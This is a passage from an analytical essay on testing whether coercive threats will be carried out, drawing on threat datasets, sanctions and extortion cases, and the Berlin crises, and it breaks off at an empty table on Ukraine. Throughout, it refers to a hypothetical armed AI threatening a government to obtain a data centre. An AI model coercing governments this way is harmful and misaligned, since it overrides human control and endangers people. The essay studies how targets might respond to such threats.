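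Tingley and Walter warn that the choices of undergraduates in a laboratory are very different from those of state leaders. For a government planning a probe, the most useful finding may be that individuals varied so much. Nearly half of the uncommitted defenders never tried to build a reputation, while many others fought regularly. Some of those who always gave in explained afterwards that they did so because 160 points was more than 70, and seem not to have thought about later rounds. A challenger who knew how often bluffers fought on average would still have known rather little about any particular bluffer.

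## How often refused threats are carried out

The government in the worked example began with a 0.4 chance that the AI was resolute, a number chosen without evidence. A real government could base its estimate on past threats, by counting how often coercers carried out the ones that targets refused. Political scientists have compiled large datasets of threats, but mostly to learn when threats succeed, and their published totals rarely show what coercers did after a refusal.

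### Military threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit, though the coercer could convey the threat by moving troops. Sechser leaves out threats made during a war. He also leaves out demands that a target accept the loss of something the coercer has already seized, because the target can obey those by doing nothing.

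Targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4%. In the other 123, they complied partly or not at all. Sechser counts all 123 of those threats as failures, including any that the coercer went on to carry out. In 1990, for example, Saddam Hussein rejected an American demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies drove his army out. Sechser records whether each coercer used force, but his article doesn't report how often force followed a refusal. Working this out from the dataset would take some care, because a coercer counts as having used force if it did so at any point in the episode, even before the target answered.

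Such a count would also mix very different coercers. Sechser includes insincere threats because targets often can't recognize them at the time. Some coercers don't intend to act. Others want a refusal as an excuse for war, which is how Sechser describes Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in 1914. If such a coercer attacks after a refusal, it has carried out its threat, but complying might not have prevented the attack.

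Coercers with nuclear weapons do poorly in these data. They obtained full compliance in only 6 of 33 episodes (18%) when they threatened states without nuclear weapons, compared with 81 of 177 (46%) in all other episodes. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) finds a 30% success rate for nuclear compellence. A government threatened by a heavily armed AI can't infer from these figures that refusing is safe, because they show only that targets often refused. The episodes also weren't mostly threats to use nuclear weapons. Sechser thinks that, of the six successes, only the Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis plausibly raised that possibility.

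Research on alliances measures follow-through more directly. A promise to defend an ally is also a deterrent threat to anyone who might attack it. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) reports that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 50% of the time between 1816 and 2003. An earlier study put the figure at around 75%. The lower figure came from updating and extending the data, so such rates can depend heavily on which cases researchers include.

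### Economic sanctions

States threaten sanctions far more often than war, and a sender (the coercer) can drop such a threat quietly. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes TIES, a dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to make another change its policies. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. In 262 of these 567, the target gave way at least partly or the two sides negotiated a settlement. In the other 305, the sender neither obtained a known concession nor imposed sanctions.

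Comparing those 305 cases with the 845 impositions suggests that senders dropped about 27% of the threats that targets held out against. Morgan and colleagues don't give this figure, and it could be far off. Senders sometimes impose sanctions without threatening them first, and if only half of the 845 impositions followed a threat, the share dropped rises to 42%. The 305 also include cases that were still open or whose outcome the researchers couldn't establish. If targets had quietly given way in half of the 305, and every imposition followed a threat, the share falls to 15%.

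The dataset's rule for ending cases adds to the uncertainty, because some threats that look abandoned may only have been postponed. If the sender never announces a decision, the case ends after a year without any mention of the sanctions in the news, and a threat repeated a month later counts as a new case. A target that relaxed after a quiet year could therefore have been wrong to do so.

These disputes are also milder than those in Sechser's list. Nearly half concern only trade, and in 71 the United States pressed other countries to exempt Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. A government that mostly wants to know whether a coercer will use weapons can't learn much from how often senders imposed the tariffs they threatened.

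### Extortion emails that nearly everyone ignored

In March 2016, a group calling itself the Armada Collective began emailing businesses to demand payment in Bitcoin by a set date. It threatened a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. The price would double if the victim missed the deadline, then rise every day. *Empty DDoS Threats* (Prince, 2016), an article for Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, reported that more than 100 of the company's existing and prospective customers had received the emails. The demands ranged from 10 to 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000.

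Cloudflare could not find an attack on any of the threatened organisations it knew of, though nearly all of them had refused to pay. Other companies in the same business told Cloudflare they had seen no attacks either. Even so, an analyst who traced the Bitcoin addresses of the group making the threats concluded that victims had sent it more than $100,000.

The group's emails asked several victims for the same amount, at the same Bitcoin address, during the same period. Since Bitcoin payments are anonymous, the group couldn't tell who had paid, so it couldn't spare those who paid and attack those who refused. Victims could have noticed this from the emails, and a target can check for the same flaw without defying the coercer. The AI in the data-centre example doesn't have this problem, since it would know whether it had received the building.

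The group had also taken its name from an earlier Armada Collective, which did attack its victims before going silent in November 2015. The new emails invited recipients to look up the name. A business that did so would have found reports of real attacks, but different people had carried them out. Prince warns that other extortion groups active at the time did carry out their threats.

The case is therefore weak evidence about extortion in general. A hundred ignored emails from one gang are good evidence about that gang but count as roughly one observation of extortionists. Ransomware gangs, which may copy a victim's files and threaten to publish them, can carry out their threats more easily. They usually deal with each victim separately, so they know who has paid, and publishing stolen files takes little effort. One would therefore expect them to carry out refused threats more often than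 the Armada imitators did.

### Why refused threats are not a fair sample

Even if a government had an accurate count of what coercers did after a refusal, it couldn't use that count directly as its starting estimate, because targets don't choose at random which threats to refuse. In Sechser's data, they seem to have refused most often when the coercer looked least serious. They complied in full with half of the threats that came with a mobilisation or another show of force, but with only one in eight of the rest.

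Suppose there are 100 coercers, half of them resolute and half bluffing. Targets can partly tell them apart, and comply with 40 of the 50 resolute coercers but only 10 of the 50 bluffers. They refuse the other 50 threats, of which 10 come from resolute coercers. A researcher who studies only the refused threats will find that 20% were carried out, although half of the coercers were resolute. Of the threats that targets obeyed, 80% were real. With the losses in the worked example, a government that faced a convincing threat and relied on the 20% figure would refuse when it should comply.

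Fearon (2002) shows in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that selection can also work in the opposite direction. He examines deterrent threats that a coercer makes after a challenge has begun, for example by mobilising its army when a rival starts to threaten an ally. His argument starts with what the challenger expects before the crisis.

1. If the challenger thinks the coercer would probably fight, it usually leaves the matter alone, and no crisis occurs for anyone to study.
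2. A few challengers go ahead anyway. They tend to care a great deal about the issue, because a leader who makes a public challenge and then backs down pays for it at home.
3. The coercer can see that such a challenger is serious. Bluffing is then likely to fail, so the coercer tends to make a threat only if it means it.
4. The threat is therefore credible, but it usually doesn't work, because the challenger had already allowed for it.

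If challengers expect little resistance, those who only want an easy gain also come forward, and the coercer has more reason to bluff. Its threat is less believable but more likely to succeed, since an opportunist won't run much risk of war. In any single crisis, a more credible threat should still work better, and Fearon doesn't claim otherwise. But across many crises, credible threats are concentrated in those with the most determined challengers.

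Fearon used this argument to explain a dispute between two pairs of researchers. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had found that deterrent threats succeeded in 34 of 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, kept only the 10 in which they thought both sides were serious, and found at most two successes. The two pairs agreed on the definition of success and attributed their different results to different readings of the history. Fearon argued that by discarding the less credible threats, Lebow and Stein had discarded the ones most likely to work.

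Fearon also compares how German leaders reacted to different opponents. In July 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg apparently thought Russia about as likely as not to fight. When Russia mobilised, the German leaders believed it would fight, but they didn't back down. They thought British intervention less likely and doubted Britain's warnings almost to the end, yet a late British warning led Bethmann to urge restraint on Austria. In 1903, Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela and expected no trouble from the United States. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although the American threat was not a strong sign of readiness for war. These cases fit the argument well, but Fearon picked them to illustrate it. Lebow and Stein's ten cases are also very few, and Lebow and Stein explained them differently,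 arguing that leaders under pressure misjudge their opponents.

A later test on sanctions found less support for this kind of reasoning. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, took a model in which the sender doesn't know whether the target would give in once sanctions began. In most conditions, the model implies that the sender carries out a refused threat with probability

v / (v + d)

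where v is what the disputed issue is worth to the target and d is the damage that a short period of sanctions would do to it. If the two are equal, the sender acts half the time. If the damage is nine times the value, it acts only one time in ten, because it takes a refusal in the face of such painful sanctions as a sign that the target will never give in. Morgan and Kobayashi tested this prediction and several others on the TIES data and found no support for them. Senders and targets seemed to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory expects. If that is right, targets may not be choosing which sanctions threats to resist very shrewdly, and the raw rate of follow-through may be less distorted than Fearon's argument suggests.

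The likely direction of the bias differs from one figure to another.

| Figure | What a target might use it to estimate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser: full compliance in 41% of episodes | How often targets would obey a demand chosen at random | Too high if coercers pick targets they expect to give in; too low because targets that yield to a hint never receive an explicit threat |
| Morgan and colleagues' data: perhaps 27% of refused sanctions threats dropped | How often a sender would back down if refused | Too high if targets resist the threats they doubt; too low if news searches miss threats that senders made and dropped in private |
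| *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*: 50% honoured | How often a state would fight for an ally | Too low if attackers choose victims whose allies they expect to stay out |
| Prince: no known attacks by the 2016 Armada group | How often an extortionist would attack | Small for this group, since nearly everyone refused; too low for extortionists who have the means to attack |

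Coercers also choose whom to threaten. A bluffer does best against a target it expects to give in, so a coercer that threatens a notoriously stubborn government probably expects to have to act. Such a government should therefore assume that a threat it refuses is more likely to be carried out than the average refused threat.

### A coercer with no record

Targets usually know something about the coercer they face. Peterson argues in *Sending a Message* that a country threatened with American sanctions looks at how the United States treated the last countries that resisted, and is less likely to give in if the United States recently backed down. An armed AI making its first demand has no such history, so the government has to decide which other coercers the AI resembles. Sechser's list covers only threats by states, and the Armada case involves criminals who may have had no means of attacking.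 Depending on the comparison, the government's starting estimate of the chance that the AI will carry out a refused threat could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 80%.

A government's own impression of the AI is also less reliable than usual. In the example of the 100 coercers, targets complied with most of the resolute ones because they could partly recognise them. A government that has never dealt with an armed AI may not know what a resolute one looks like. If it can't tell resolute AIs from bluffing ones at all, the example's figures give a 50% chance that the AI is resolute however it seems, instead of 80% if it seems resolute and 20% if it seems to be bluffing.

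The historical rates give a government reason to treat a threat as neither certain to be carried out nor certainly empty. For moderate threats, that may be enough to make a test worth considering, since testing was the best course in the worked example for a fairly wide range of starting estimates. The rates are much less useful when the threatened harm is enormous, as in the version of the example where refusing made sense only if the chance of resolve was below 0.03. Under Laplace's rule, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, a government that started with no information would need to see 32 coercers of the same kind refused without any of them acting before its estimate fell that low. These would have to be different coercers, not one coercer making repeated threats.

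## Limited probes in the Berlin crises, 1948 to 1963

Datasets of past threats rarely show how a coercer reacts to a small act of defiance, which is what a government planning a probe most needs to know. Berlin provides a long record of such reactions. The Soviet Union and the Western powers tested each other there for fifteen years, often at the same few checkpoints, and many of their orders and telegrams are now public.

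After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Germany into four zones and Berlin into four sectors. The three Western sectors, together called West Berlin, lay deep inside the Soviet zone, which became East Germany in 1949. According to Carter's *The U.S. Military Response to the 1960–1962 Berlin Crisis*, a US Army history, the main road to the city was a 105-mile autobahn from Helmstedt, on the West German border. Written agreements guaranteed Western access by air. The National Archives' *Convoys! Allied Access to Berlin* explains that land access was much less secure, and junior officers at the checkpoints often argued over small points of procedure.

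The United States warned that an attack on West Berlin would mean war, and it backed the warning with a garrison in the city. The garrison was too small to hold West Berlin but large enough, as George and Smoke explain, that the Soviets could take the city quickly only with an unmistakable large-scale attack. The Soviet Union made compellent threats to cut off access unless the Western powers negotiated, recognised East Germany or left. Soviet leaders therefore probed to find out what the United States would defend, and Western leaders probed to find out whether the Soviets would close the access routes.

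### Trains and aeroplanes in 1948

At the end of March 1948, Soviet officials announced that their guards would check the papers and baggage of Americans travelling to Berlin on military trains. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, sent trains to see whether the Soviets would insist on the checks. The soldiers on board had orders to keep inspectors off, but not to shoot unless the Soviets shot first. One train's commander let the inspectors on and continued to Berlin. Other commanders refused and had to turn back. Soviet railway staff switched a later test train onto a siding, where it sat for a few days before withdrawing.

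The Americans learned that the Soviets meant to enforce the inspections, but not whether they would use violence to do so. A signalman could divert a train onto a siding without violence, and the Americans would then have had to start the fighting themselves, over control of the railway points.

In late June, the Soviets closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. George and Smoke think the aim was to make the Western powers choose between staying in the city and setting up an independent West German state. Clay proposed sending an armed convoy up the autobahn, with engineers to repair any broken bridges, and expected the Soviets to let it through. Washington would not approve this. The convoy might have started a war, or the Soviets might have stranded it, like the train, by destroying one bridge in front of it and another behind. *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie* (Trauschweizer 2006),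 a study of Clay's later role in Berlin, reports that he withdrew his call for a military response and asked for an airlift instead.

The airlift defied the blockade completely but required no violence from the Western powers. For nearly eleven months, their aircraft carried more than two million tons of food and coal to about two million people. The Soviets could have stopped an aircraft in flight only by shooting it down, in a corridor they had agreed to in writing. Their fighters harassed the transports but did not shoot them down, and in May 1949 the Soviets lifted the blockade. The Western powers had learned that the Soviet Union would keep up pressure on the ground for most of a year but would not fire the first shot to enforce the blockade, and the Soviets had learned that they had badly underestimated how much the West could carry by air.

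The United States was also bluffing, at least in part. In July 1948, President Truman sent B-29s to Europe, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs.

The Soviets might have let Clay's armed convoy pass, as he expected, or they might have fought it. Their restraint towards unarmed transport aircraft is weak evidence of how they would have treated an armed column on a road they had closed.

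### Three trucks in November 1958

On 10 November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in a speech that it was time for East Germany to take control of access to Berlin, which seemed to threaten a new blockade. By then the success of the earlier airlift had become a problem for the Americans. In a telegram from Moscow reproduced by Alpha History, the American ambassador deplored talk of another airlift. He argued that if the Soviets thought the West would settle for one, they would be encouraged to push ahead, and the United States would have to keep supplying the city by air indefinitely.

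Four days after the speech, Soviet officials at the Babelsberg checkpoint outside Berlin held three covered US Army trucks because the soldiers would not let them look inside. According to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at Berlin to the Department of State*, the Soviets stopped the trucks at 1 p.m. At 8.45 p.m. General Hamlett, the American commandant in Berlin, put his garrison on alert, moved a platoon of tanks to the border and asked his superior, General Hodes, for permission to rescue the convoy. He also told an American diplomat to protest at Soviet headquarters and describe these preparations. The diplomat had trouble finding anyone to speak to, but he delivered the message. The Soviets let the trucks go, and they were back in Berlin by 10.30 p.m. George and Smoke say the Soviets held them for eight and a half hours, which would put the release at about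 9.30.

Shortly afterwards, Hodes told Hamlett that he could not authorise a rescue. Hamlett had therefore threatened a rescue that he had no permission to carry out. If the Soviets had held the trucks a little longer, they might have discovered this.

The next morning Hamlett told Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin, that the Soviets had been forced to back down. George and Smoke see the same incident as a probe by Soviet leaders who may have been surprised that Khrushchev's speech had brought so little reaction, and were "dipping a second toe in the water". Both accounts could be right, because the Soviets gave up the trucks but also learned that an American commander would bring up tanks over a baggage check, and that he would wait almost eight hours to do so.

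General Lauris Norstad, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, also thought the Soviets were probing and wanted to probe back. He told Washington that he would send a test convoy to Berlin unless instructed otherwise. If the Soviets stopped it and a protest didn't free it within a few hours, he would rescue it "by minimum force necessary". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to carry out this plan at once. President Eisenhower sympathised but thought the allies should have a say first, and he suspended all convoys while he consulted them.

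Norstad's convoy would have been more informative than Clay's trains, because the Soviets could not have shunted it onto a siding and waited, as they could with a train. The plan was also more dangerous, since it called for force within hours unless Washington intervened. Eisenhower removed that danger, but for several days the Americans stayed off the road even though the Soviets had not closed it. George and Smoke point out that Eisenhower's memoirs give no sign that he worried this would encourage the Soviets.

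Eisenhower lifted the suspension before 27 November, and the convoys went through without incident. This does not show that the Soviets were bluffing, because a resolute Soviet government would probably have let the convoys pass as well. The Soviets were about to give the West six months to negotiate, so they had little reason to close the road before the deadline.

### Treating East Germans as Soviet agents

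The Western governments also had to decide what to do if their convoys found East German guards at the checkpoints instead of Soviet ones. They did not recognise East Germany, and obeying its officials might look like recognition. Hamlett described three options to Brandt. The Western powers could refuse to deal with the East Germans and force their way through, or they could stop using the roads, which he called a "self-imposed blockade". They could also accept East German controls under protest, on the grounds that the guards were only acting for the Soviets. Brandt thought this last option was a step in the wrong direction but the best of the three.

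On 26 November, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, took up the same idea at a press conference. He said he could accept East German officials as "agents" of the Soviet Union, provided the Soviets remained responsible for keeping the routes open. This was partial compliance, because the West would accept East Germans at the checkpoints but keep its traffic and its legal position.

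Dulles thought the Soviets were acting mainly from fear for their own security and wanted more status for East Germany. As George and Smoke describe his reasoning, an offer on that point would prevent the crisis if he was right and at least clarify what was really in dispute if he was wrong. His offer therefore tested what the Soviets wanted, but he could learn little from it about whether they would carry out their threat.

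The Soviet note of 27 November came too soon to be a reply to the press conference, but its careful wording led George and Smoke to suspect that the Soviets had already heard about the offer in private. The Soviets demanded more than a change of guards. They wanted West Berlin to become a "free city" on terms that would have put it largely under East German control.

George and Smoke credit Dulles with seeing that threats were of little use against a diplomatic challenge, but they criticise the government for not restating its commitment to Berlin at the same time. They argue that a statement would have had almost no drawback, whereas silence might mislead the Soviets. Eisenhower had kept quiet because he didn't want to look "edgy". Hamlett and Brandt also thought that enough had been said, and Hamlett feared that repeating the guarantee would cast doubt on it. George and Smoke's argument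 is stronger, because a target that is probing out of uncertainty about what the coercer will defend has the same reason to probe again if the coercer stays silent.

### The deadline that lapsed

George and Smoke think the Soviets left the note's six-month deadline vague on purpose. Nearly anything the West did in six months could be called "negotiations", so the Soviets could end the crisis whenever they liked. Two days after the note, Khrushchev said privately that talks only had to start within the six months. According to George and Smoke, Soviet doctrine held that even a risk that wasn't small was acceptable if the government could reduce it at any time.

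The delay also let the Soviets watch the Western governments argue with each other before doing anything irreversible. The possibility of a blockade might divide the allies, because each government could imagine a different danger and favour a different concession, whereas a real blockade would have united them, as it had in 1948. But the vagueness of the threat also reduced the pressure. American and British officials were relieved by the note because they read it as a promise that nothing would happen for six months.

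By May 1959 the Soviets had settled for a meeting of foreign ministers, and the deadline passed almost unnoticed. They had also gained an invitation for Khrushchev to visit the United States and a promise of a summit, which Eisenhower had long resisted. Dulles had put together a package of minor concessions, but the Soviets turned it down, apparently expecting a better one later.

George and Smoke argue that the Soviets gained more from threatening to hand over the routes than they would have from doing it. Trauschweizer also doubts that Khrushchev meant to act, because West Berlin's exposed position let him put pressure on the West whenever he wanted. On either view, Khrushchev lost little by letting the deadline pass in May 1959 and could still use the threat, even if a Western official might have concluded that it was empty. He repeated it in June 1961, when he told the new American president,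 John F. Kennedy, in Vienna that he would sign a treaty with East Germany in December.

### Plans for a graduated probe

After Vienna, Kennedy asked Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, for advice. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, Acheson argued that the Soviets would change their purpose only if the United States won a "test of will". But the military had few ways to conduct one. According to Carter, the Joint Chiefs revised their plans to send probes along the autobahn and complained that they had too few troops in Europe to make them work. If superior forces turned back a small probe, the president would have to choose between humiliation and nuclear war.

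American intelligence analysts thought the East Germans could stop a small column just by obstructing it. They expected the Soviets to order a large column to leave and, if it refused, to defeat it quickly. So a small probe might show only that the other side could block the road, while a large one might start the war it was supposed to prevent.

Allied planners tried to solve this through the orders they gave the probe's commander. Draft instructions from November 1961 allowed him to push through or drive around obstacles on the autobahn and its verges, but not to open fire first. If fired on, he could fire back to get his men out. His main task was to establish beyond doubt that somebody was denying the allies access to Berlin. The column was meant to make the Soviets either let it through or use force in public.

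On 20 October 1961, Kennedy set out a wider plan for a blockade. Trauschweizer describes its stages:

1. A unit of about platoon size would test the road. Live Oak, the allied staff that planned for Berlin emergencies, would oversee it.
2. If the Soviets stopped it, the allies would impose an economic embargo, harass Soviet shipping and go to the United Nations while they gathered larger forces.
3. They would then attack into East Germany with whole divisions.
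4. If the Soviets still did not back down, Kennedy would authorise the use of some nuclear weapons, which he accepted might lead to general nuclear war.

The plan gave the Soviets several chances to reconsider. Its weakness was that each step was much larger than the last. The first stage used a platoon of a few dozen men and the third a division of many thousands, so the allies might learn little from the first about how the Soviets would react to the third.

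### A column on the autobahn

Before dawn on 13 August 1961, East German police and soldiers closed the border between East and West Berlin, and workers began putting up the Wall. More than 30,000 refugees had crossed to the West in July alone. American plans dealt with threats to Western troops and their access to the city, and nobody had prepared for a barrier to keep East Germans in. Officers in the garrison drew up a plan to bulldoze it, but their commander refused because the barrier stood a metre or two inside East Berlin, so removing it would make the Americans the aggressors. The Soviets and East Germans learned that the American commitment did not cover free movement across the city.

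Kennedy still wanted to show that the American defence commitment covered West Berlin. On 17 August 1961 he ordered a reinforced battle group to drive there from West Germany, over the objections of his generals, who thought it would weaken NATO's defences without making the city defensible. *Tensions ran high at Checkpoint Charlie in 1961*, a US Army article, puts the force at 1,500 men with a battery of howitzers, in addition to the 4,300 soldiers already in Berlin.

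Norstad and his army commander used the contingency plans for a probe. Under these plans, the column would drive around undefended obstacles. If it met a superior force, it would halt and try to hold its position, and its commander could withdraw if it risked being surrounded. The first vehicles reached the Soviet checkpoint at Marienborn at 6.30 a.m. on 20 August. The guards let them through after what Carter calls perfunctory challenges, and the soldiers paraded through West Berlin that afternoon.

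The march succeeded as a show of American commitment, but it was a poor test of Khrushchev's resolve. The Soviets had not closed the road to Western troops, and his new deadline was four months away. He would have had good reason to let the column pass even if he intended to close the road in December. The Americans therefore learned very little when he let it through, though they would have learned a great deal from a refusal.

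### The tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

Clay returned to Berlin in September as Kennedy's special representative. He was convinced that the Soviets did not want a war over the city and that giving up rights a little at a time made war more likely. On 21 September he flew by helicopter to Steinstücken, a village of 190 people that belonged to the American sector but lay entirely inside East Germany. Three American military policemen moved in the next day, and helicopters took out seven East German refugees trapped there. East German guards did not interfere. Norstad approved the flights but refused to send a road convoy, and told Vice President Johnson that Clay's probes carried a very high risk of war.

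Clay expected the next dispute at Checkpoint Charlie, the crossing into East Berlin on Friedrichstrasse. American officials had long crossed without showing papers to East Germans. Clay wanted to make the Soviets take public responsibility for the border, so that nobody could treat East Germany as sovereign there. He proposed that if the East Germans put up a barrier, American tanks should break through it and wait in East Berlin until the Soviets agreed to talk. Kennedy approved a more limited version suggested by the State Department, in which two or three tanks would destroy the barrier and return immediately to the Western side. Officials pointed out that this avoided the problem of how to get the tanks out again.

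The test came on the evening of 22 October, when East German guards stopped Allan Lightner, the senior American diplomat in Berlin, on his way to the opera and demanded his identity papers. He refused to show them, and armed American soldiers eventually escorted his car through. A Soviet officer said the guards had exceeded their authority. But the guards stopped two more American cars on 24 October, and over the next three days the Americans repeatedly sent civilian cars across, escorted by military police and backed by tanks.

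On the afternoon of 27 October the American tanks left the crossing, but returned within fifteen minutes when seven Soviet tanks approached. The Soviet tanks withdrew, but Khrushchev then ordered ten forward to face the ten American tanks. Carter puts the distance between them at 300 yards.

Clay was talking to Kennedy on the telephone when he learned that the Soviets were bringing up another twenty tanks. That would give them thirty, exactly the number the Americans had in Berlin. Clay took the match as a good sign, since it suggested that the Soviets had counted carefully and wanted neither to look weak nor to gain an advantage. The size of the Soviet response was more informative than the fact that they had responded, because a government preparing to fight would have had little reason to stop at thirty.

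Meanwhile, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, was in contact with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer working under cover at the embassy in Washington. The president used this channel to ask Khrushchev to remove the tanks within 24 hours. The standoff lasted seventeen hours. The Soviet tanks withdrew at 10.45 a.m. on 28 October, and the American ones followed a little over an hour later.

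Clay had shown that the Soviets, not the East Germans, controlled the border. According to Trauschweizer, Kennedy learned that he could confront the Soviets without automatically sliding into war. Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, later called the episode a "silly confrontation" caused by Clay's "macho inclinations", and most recent historians have criticised the risk. Trauschweizer disagrees, arguing that Kennedy knew what Clay intended, backed him, and used the result to negotiate from a stronger position.

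But Rusk had a good reason for his view. As he reminded Clay during the crisis, access to East Berlin was not a vital American interest. The standoff showed that the Soviets would match American tanks at a crossing inside the city, but it gave little evidence of whether they would cut the autobahn to West Berlin, which mattered far more.

The Americans also made little use of the right they had defended. Carter writes that the army command asked official personnel to stay out of East Berlin and stopped testing access at the crossing. On 26 October, before the tanks faced each other, Washington had sent its Moscow embassy a conditional offer to have Americans in civilian clothes show identity documents (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1961). On 3 November it told the Berlin mission not to have official civilians show them, according to Kohler's *Memorandum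 From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*. Trauschweizer says the United States settled for an arrangement in which Soviet officials had to identify themselves too.

In February 1962 the Soviets probed Western access to the air corridors by announcing that they would close them temporarily for exercises. Clay wanted fighters to escort civilian aircraft, but Kennedy followed Norstad's more cautious advice. In Trauschweizer's account, the corridors stayed open only above 10,000 feet, which Clay regarded as a needless surrender of Western rights.

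### Counting soldiers in 1963

The last serious dispute was over whether soldiers had to get out of their trucks at the autobahn checkpoints. Soviet guards wanted to count the soldiers, officially to make sure that a convoy had not picked up anyone escaping from East Germany. The Americans let soldiers dismount from larger convoys as a courtesy but denied that the Soviets could demand it. The two sides also argued over whether drivers should lower the tailgates so that the guards could see inside.

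From 10 to 12 October 1963, the Soviets held up American convoys because the soldiers would not dismount. *Memorandum From the Department of State to the Mission*, sent to the American mission to NATO a few days later, explains that under American rules soldiers dismounted if a convoy carried at least 31 passengers, not counting each vehicle's driver and assistant driver. Senior Soviet officials may not have known the rule. The State Department concluded that the Soviet government had not intended a major confrontation, and that the commander at Marienborn might have started the incident on his own.

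American officials closer to the events disagreed about the reason for the delay. The mission in Berlin thought it was deliberate and politically motivated from the start, while the embassy in Moscow blamed middle-ranking Soviet officers in Germany and confusion about the rules. Despite their experience and good access to information, these officials could not tell whether the Soviet government had tested the United States or an officer had misunderstood the rules.

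On 16 October the Soviets stopped a British convoy of nine trucks and 28 men for nine hours, according to the newspaper report *British Trucks To Use Berlin Autobahn Again*. By the end of the month, the allies had drafted a common set of procedures to present to the Soviet Union. The procedures made any later incident easier to interpret, because a Soviet officer who had seen them could not break them out of ignorance. When another hold-up followed in early November, Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that nobody could still blame it on a misunderstanding by junior officers.

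The Americans then sent 22 men in ten trucks through Marienborn, and the Soviets let them through in twenty minutes. The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that this did not test Soviet intentions. Men in such small convoys had never had to dismount, so the guards would have let them through whether or not they planned to keep harassing larger convoys. Western officials said larger convoys would follow as the real test. The two sides eventually agreed on convoy procedures that prevented another major dispute on the road, according to *Autobahn Crises, October-November 1963*, a notice about a retired army historian's research.

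### Why the probes did not lead to war

Most of these probes were easy to reverse, and the side running them could usually stop without giving up anything it had held before.

| Probe | Who ran it | How that side could stop | Who would have had to use force next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test trains, 1948 | United States | Send the trains back | United States |
| Airlift, 1948–49 | Western powers | Stop flying | Soviet Union |
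| Detention of three trucks, 1958 | Soviet Union | Release them | United States |
| Battle group, 1961 | United States | Turn around | Soviet Union or East Germany |
| Checkpoint Charlie, 1961 | United States, then both sides | Drive the tanks away | Either side |
| Convoy hold-ups, 1963 | Soviet Union | Let the convoys go | United States |

In the disputes over the trains, the airlift and the battle group, the side that would have had to shoot first gave way, which fits a common explanation of such contests. That explanation does not fit 1958 or 1963, when the Americans would have had to shoot first but the Soviets released the trucks anyway. Holding a convoy also became more politically damaging over time. In 1963, the State Department thought senior Soviet leaders might have intervened once they saw that the dispute was endangering their wider foreign policy.

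Time also let officials contact the other side. The trucks sat at Babelsberg in 1958 long enough for a diplomat to find a Soviet officer. The tanks stood still long enough for Robert Kennedy to use his private channel. Norstad's convoy plan would have allowed only a few hours, and might have ended in a rescue before anyone had established whether the Soviet government had ordered the obstruction.

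A small violation could not lead to war without a further decision. The United States threatened nuclear war over Berlin throughout these years, but a president would have had to order it, and neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy regarded a delayed truck as a reason to do so. Officials in Washington also rejected or changed several proposals from the field. They refused Clay's convoy in 1948 and changed his plan for the barrier in 1961. During the Checkpoint Charlie crisis, Rusk rejected Clay's proposal to raid deep into East Berlin and tear down parts of the Wall on the way back.

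The peaceful outcome is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If each of the six probes in the table had carried an independent one-in-ten chance of leading to serious fighting, all six would still have ended peacefully 53% of the time. The record therefore can't settle the disagreement between Clay, who thought the risk was slight, and Norstad, who thought it was very high.

Some of the danger came from people neither government could closely control. The Globalist's *Berlin 1961* (2011) describes a 24-year-old American lieutenant who faced the Soviet tanks at Checkpoint Charlie with a bullet in his rifle's chamber and the safety off. An American tank commander there worried that a nervous soldier might fire or that a driver might step on the accelerator by mistake.

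Clay had also built a copy of the Wall, without telling his superiors, and had soldiers practise knocking it down. General Bruce Clarke, who commanded the US Army in Europe, stopped the exercise when he heard about it. But Soviet intelligence found out too, and officials in Moscow began to fear that the Americans planned to interfere with Soviet rights in East Berlin. Some of the people deciding how to respond to the American tanks may therefore have thought an attack on the Wall was starting, while Clay thought he was testing a rule about identity papers.

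## Western arms for Ukraine and Russian nuclear threats

Most of the Berlin probes were easy to reverse. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies defied Russian threats by sending Ukraine weapons. This was harder to reverse, because they could stop the shipments but could not recall weapons Ukraine had already fired.

As the invasion began, President Vladimir Putin warned that foreign governments that interfered would face "consequences such as they have never seen in their history". *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (Stein 2023), a political scientist's study of the first sixteen months of the war, calls this a thinly veiled nuclear threat. Russia, the coercer, was trying to deter Ukraine's supporters, but Putin did not specify which acts were forbidden or what the punishment would be. Western governments partly complied by keeping their own forces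 out of the fighting. They defied the rest of the threat through salami tactics, sending slightly more powerful weapons each time.

### Eight steps

The table lists the main steps up to November 2024. Most of the dates and Russian statements come from Stein and The Moscow Times' *Timeline* (2025). The entry on tanks draws on EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, and Horovitz and Stolze's (2023) chronology of Russian nuclear statements. The warning about fighter jets comes from The Day's *Biden shows growing appetite to cross Putin's red lines*.

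| Date | Step | Russian warning before it | Russian reaction after it |
|---|---|---|---|
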